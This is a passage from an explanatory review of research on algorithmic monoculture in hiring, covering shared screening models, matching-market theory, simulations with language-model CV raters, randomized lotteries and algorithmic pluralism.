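They also tested 939 applicants on 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all of them. But people apply for only a few jobs. To reduce their chance of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions of the kind that similar applicants sought. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

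Shared screening can also affect whole groups. Across all positions, Black applicants were recommended at 90 per cent of the white rate, above the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use to identify possible discrimination. But in 10.6 per cent of positions, their rate was significantly below four fifths of the most successful group's, and 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture generally makes a group more likely to be excluded, and argue that bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in many. The pymetrics data suggest that auditors must still check each position separately for bias.

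### What changes when the number of jobs is fixed

An applicant who fails one firm's screening may still find a job elsewhere. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with more applicants than jobs, in which firms adjust their standards until they fill every job. In this model, sharing an algorithm changes who finds work and where, but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan base their main argument on this point.

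Suppose two firms have 25 jobs each, 100 people apply to both, and half prefer one firm while half prefer the other. If the firms rank the applicants identically, the same 50 people receive offers from both, and each takes the job they prefer. If the firms' rankings are unrelated, each firm has to make about 29 offers to fill its jobs. About 9 people receive both offers, while 41 receive just one, often from the firm they like less. About 29 of the 50 people hired get their first choice, compared with all 50 under the shared ranking.

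Employers have the opposite interest. When many firms judge applicants separately, a strong applicant needs a high enough score from only one of them. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants, even if each firm's judgement is poor. This holds only if very large errors are rare. If they are common, a weak applicant can easily get one very high score by luck, and hiring becomes close to random.

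A shared algorithm mainly hurts strong applicants whom it underrates. Weaker applicants whom it overrates gain jobs, and applicants who are hired have more choice of employer. Sharing also makes some applicants less likely to get a job at all but more likely to get the one they want most.

A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of applying widely. When firms judge separately, each extra application gives another chance of a high score, which helps people who can send many. Peng and Garg note that US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

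Even if the number of jobless people is fixed, the same people could be jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this can happen with varied algorithms too. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still without a job. With a shared ranking, the same reversal would have changed who was left out. This example shows only that variety does not guarantee turnover. It is little evidence of which system leaves people unemployed for longer in practice.

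### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues, whose work on shared wrong answers appeared earlier, tested these predictions with real CVs and job descriptions. They asked 20 language models from five developers to rate 60 CVs against 30 jobs, and rated some of the pairs themselves as a standard of quality. They then compared five ways in which firms might rank applicants:

- Every firm uses the same model, picked at random.
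- Each firm uses a random model from one developer.
- Each firm uses one of the developers' latest models.
- Each firm uses a random model from all 20.
- Each firm ranks applicants at random, without a model.

In the first test, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms shared a single model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, that share would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. When the 20 firms used different language models, the share was about 20 per cent, roughly what five or six independent random rankings would produce. Using only the latest models, or only one developer's, raised exclusion somewhat, but the increase was small compared with the effect of a single shared model.

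But a low exclusion rate is not always good. Twenty perfectly accurate models would all choose the same quarter of the applicants for the same job, and 75 per cent would again receive no interview. The 20 per cent figure therefore includes both suitable applicants whom all the models wrongly rejected and unsuitable applicants whom they correctly rejected.

The second test was a full market, in which each firm had one job and each applicant could accept only one offer. Employers made the best hires, as rated by the researchers, when they used the latest models. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A single shared model produced the worst hires of any arrangement that used language models. It was as accurate on average as the randomly chosen models, so the difference between those two arrangements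 shows the benefit of variety itself.

The arrangement that was best for employers used the five latest models, which came from five different developers. The researchers did not test a market in which every firm used the single most accurate model, so these results do not show that employers should all use the best model. A regulator would most need that comparison before requiring employers to use different developers.

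Applicants who found jobs got the best placements when all firms shared a single model. Firms then rank applicants identically, so the top applicant can choose any job, the next can choose from the rest, and so on. With 30 jobs and random preferences, the people hired would get about their third choice on average, although the last person hired would have to take whatever job remained. When firms disagree, applicants get offers from fewer firms, so they have less choice.

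In the simulation, as predicted, applying widely also helped less when firms shared a single model. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. With a shared model, they were only about twice as likely.

### Lotteries for interviews and jobs

If different developers' models still reject many of the same people, employers could instead add randomness to their decisions. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that a person with a slightly weaker claim to a scarce good still has a claim, and that a lottery respects it by giving them a chance, with better odds for stronger claims. Jain and colleagues add that a model's scores are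 uncertain, so a strict cutoff between two similar scores treats an uncertain difference as certain.

A lottery among all applicants would often select unsuitable people, so they also propose a partial lottery. Suppose an employer can interview 50 of 200 applicants. It interviews the 25 with the highest scores and draws another 25 by lot from the next 50, with better odds for higher scores. If ten employers with the same ranking made separate draws, someone with a 50 per cent chance in each would miss all ten only 0.1 per cent of the time. The number of people rejected by all ten would fall from 150 without a lottery to about 125.

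Jain and colleagues simulated hiring by employers whose scores differed slightly. When there were more than two employers, a partial lottery that reduced the expected quality of selections by 2 per cent cut systemic exclusion by more than 20 per cent. They also used Swiss records to test how well such a lottery would direct help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Assigning half the places at random to people near the cutoff reduced accuracy by only 0.8 per cent.

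The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient would die without a medicine and another would only lose a finger, the second should have no chance of getting it. A partial lottery largely answers this objection by keeping the strongest and weakest claims out of the draw. But it also gives no chance to the 125 lowest-scoring applicants in the example above, including anyone the model has badly underrated.

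Jain and colleagues suggest a separate lottery for people unlike those in the training data, because their scores are the least reliable. In the Swiss test, about 20 per cent of people entered this lottery, which filled 2 per cent of the places. There were enough places overall for a quarter of the people, but each person in the lottery had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of getting one. Such a lottery therefore does little to make up for the gap in the data.

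Hedden and Raghavan question the theory of fairness, arguing that when one candidate deserves a job more than another, fairness may require giving it to that candidate. Even if the fair odds were 90 to 10, giving the stronger candidate the job for certain would be closer to those odds than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against giving unequal candidates equal odds, but it is weaker when the model cannot tell which candidate is stronger.

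Employers also have little reason to run lotteries voluntarily, because any worse hires hurt the employer while most of the benefit goes to applicants. The draws must be separate for each employer, because if a vendor made one random draw and sent the result to all ten, the same applicants would again be rejected everywhere.

### More routes to the same job

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) look beyond the choice of model to all the ways a person can reach an opportunity. They draw on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass to reach many other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and failing it makes those opportunities hard or impossible to reach. They argue that a severe bottleneck needs attention even when its decisions are accurate.

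In their view, only variety in who receives opportunities is essential. Variety in a model's components, its criteria, the decision process and the decision-makers matters only as far as it helps to produce that. Hiring would still lack the essential variety if a hundred employers with different models all chose the same small group. A single algorithm could provide it by giving 99 per cent of people a good opportunity and excluding a different 1 per cent each year.

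In hiring, the most useful change may be to how employers assess applicants rather than to which supplier they use. Suppose every employer's software rejects people with gaps in their employment history. Each employer may think its filter is reasonable, but together they shut out people who stopped work to care for a child or recover from an illness. Letting applicants explain a gap would give them another route to an interview, even if all the employers kept the same model. Employers could also give more weight to skills or aim to hire from the local community.

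One objection is that this approach gives regulators a goal without a clear threshold. *Algorithmic Pluralism* does not say how many people can be rejected by every employer before a bottleneck becomes too severe. If the number of jobs is fixed, an extra route for one person means someone else misses out, so a regulator would still have to decide whose claim was stronger.

Requirements that differ between employers can also favour people with more money and time. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of US colleges accept only the SAT entrance exam and half only the ACT. A student who can prepare for both can apply everywhere, while other students can apply to only half the colleges. If every college accepted either exam, each student could take the one that suited them and still apply everywhere. For hiring, this suggests that each employer should offer several ways to qualify, because applicants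 gain less if each employer demands something different.

No employer can check on its own whether such changes work, because it cannot see whom its competitors reject. Jain and colleagues want the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, to collect this information and look for people whom a whole sector turns away. The agency already collects yearly figures from larger employers, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that these are anonymous totals, which cannot show whether the same person was rejected everywhere. Vendors hold better records, and one of them, pymetrics, shared its data voluntarily. The researchers worry that their critical findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They therefore suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.
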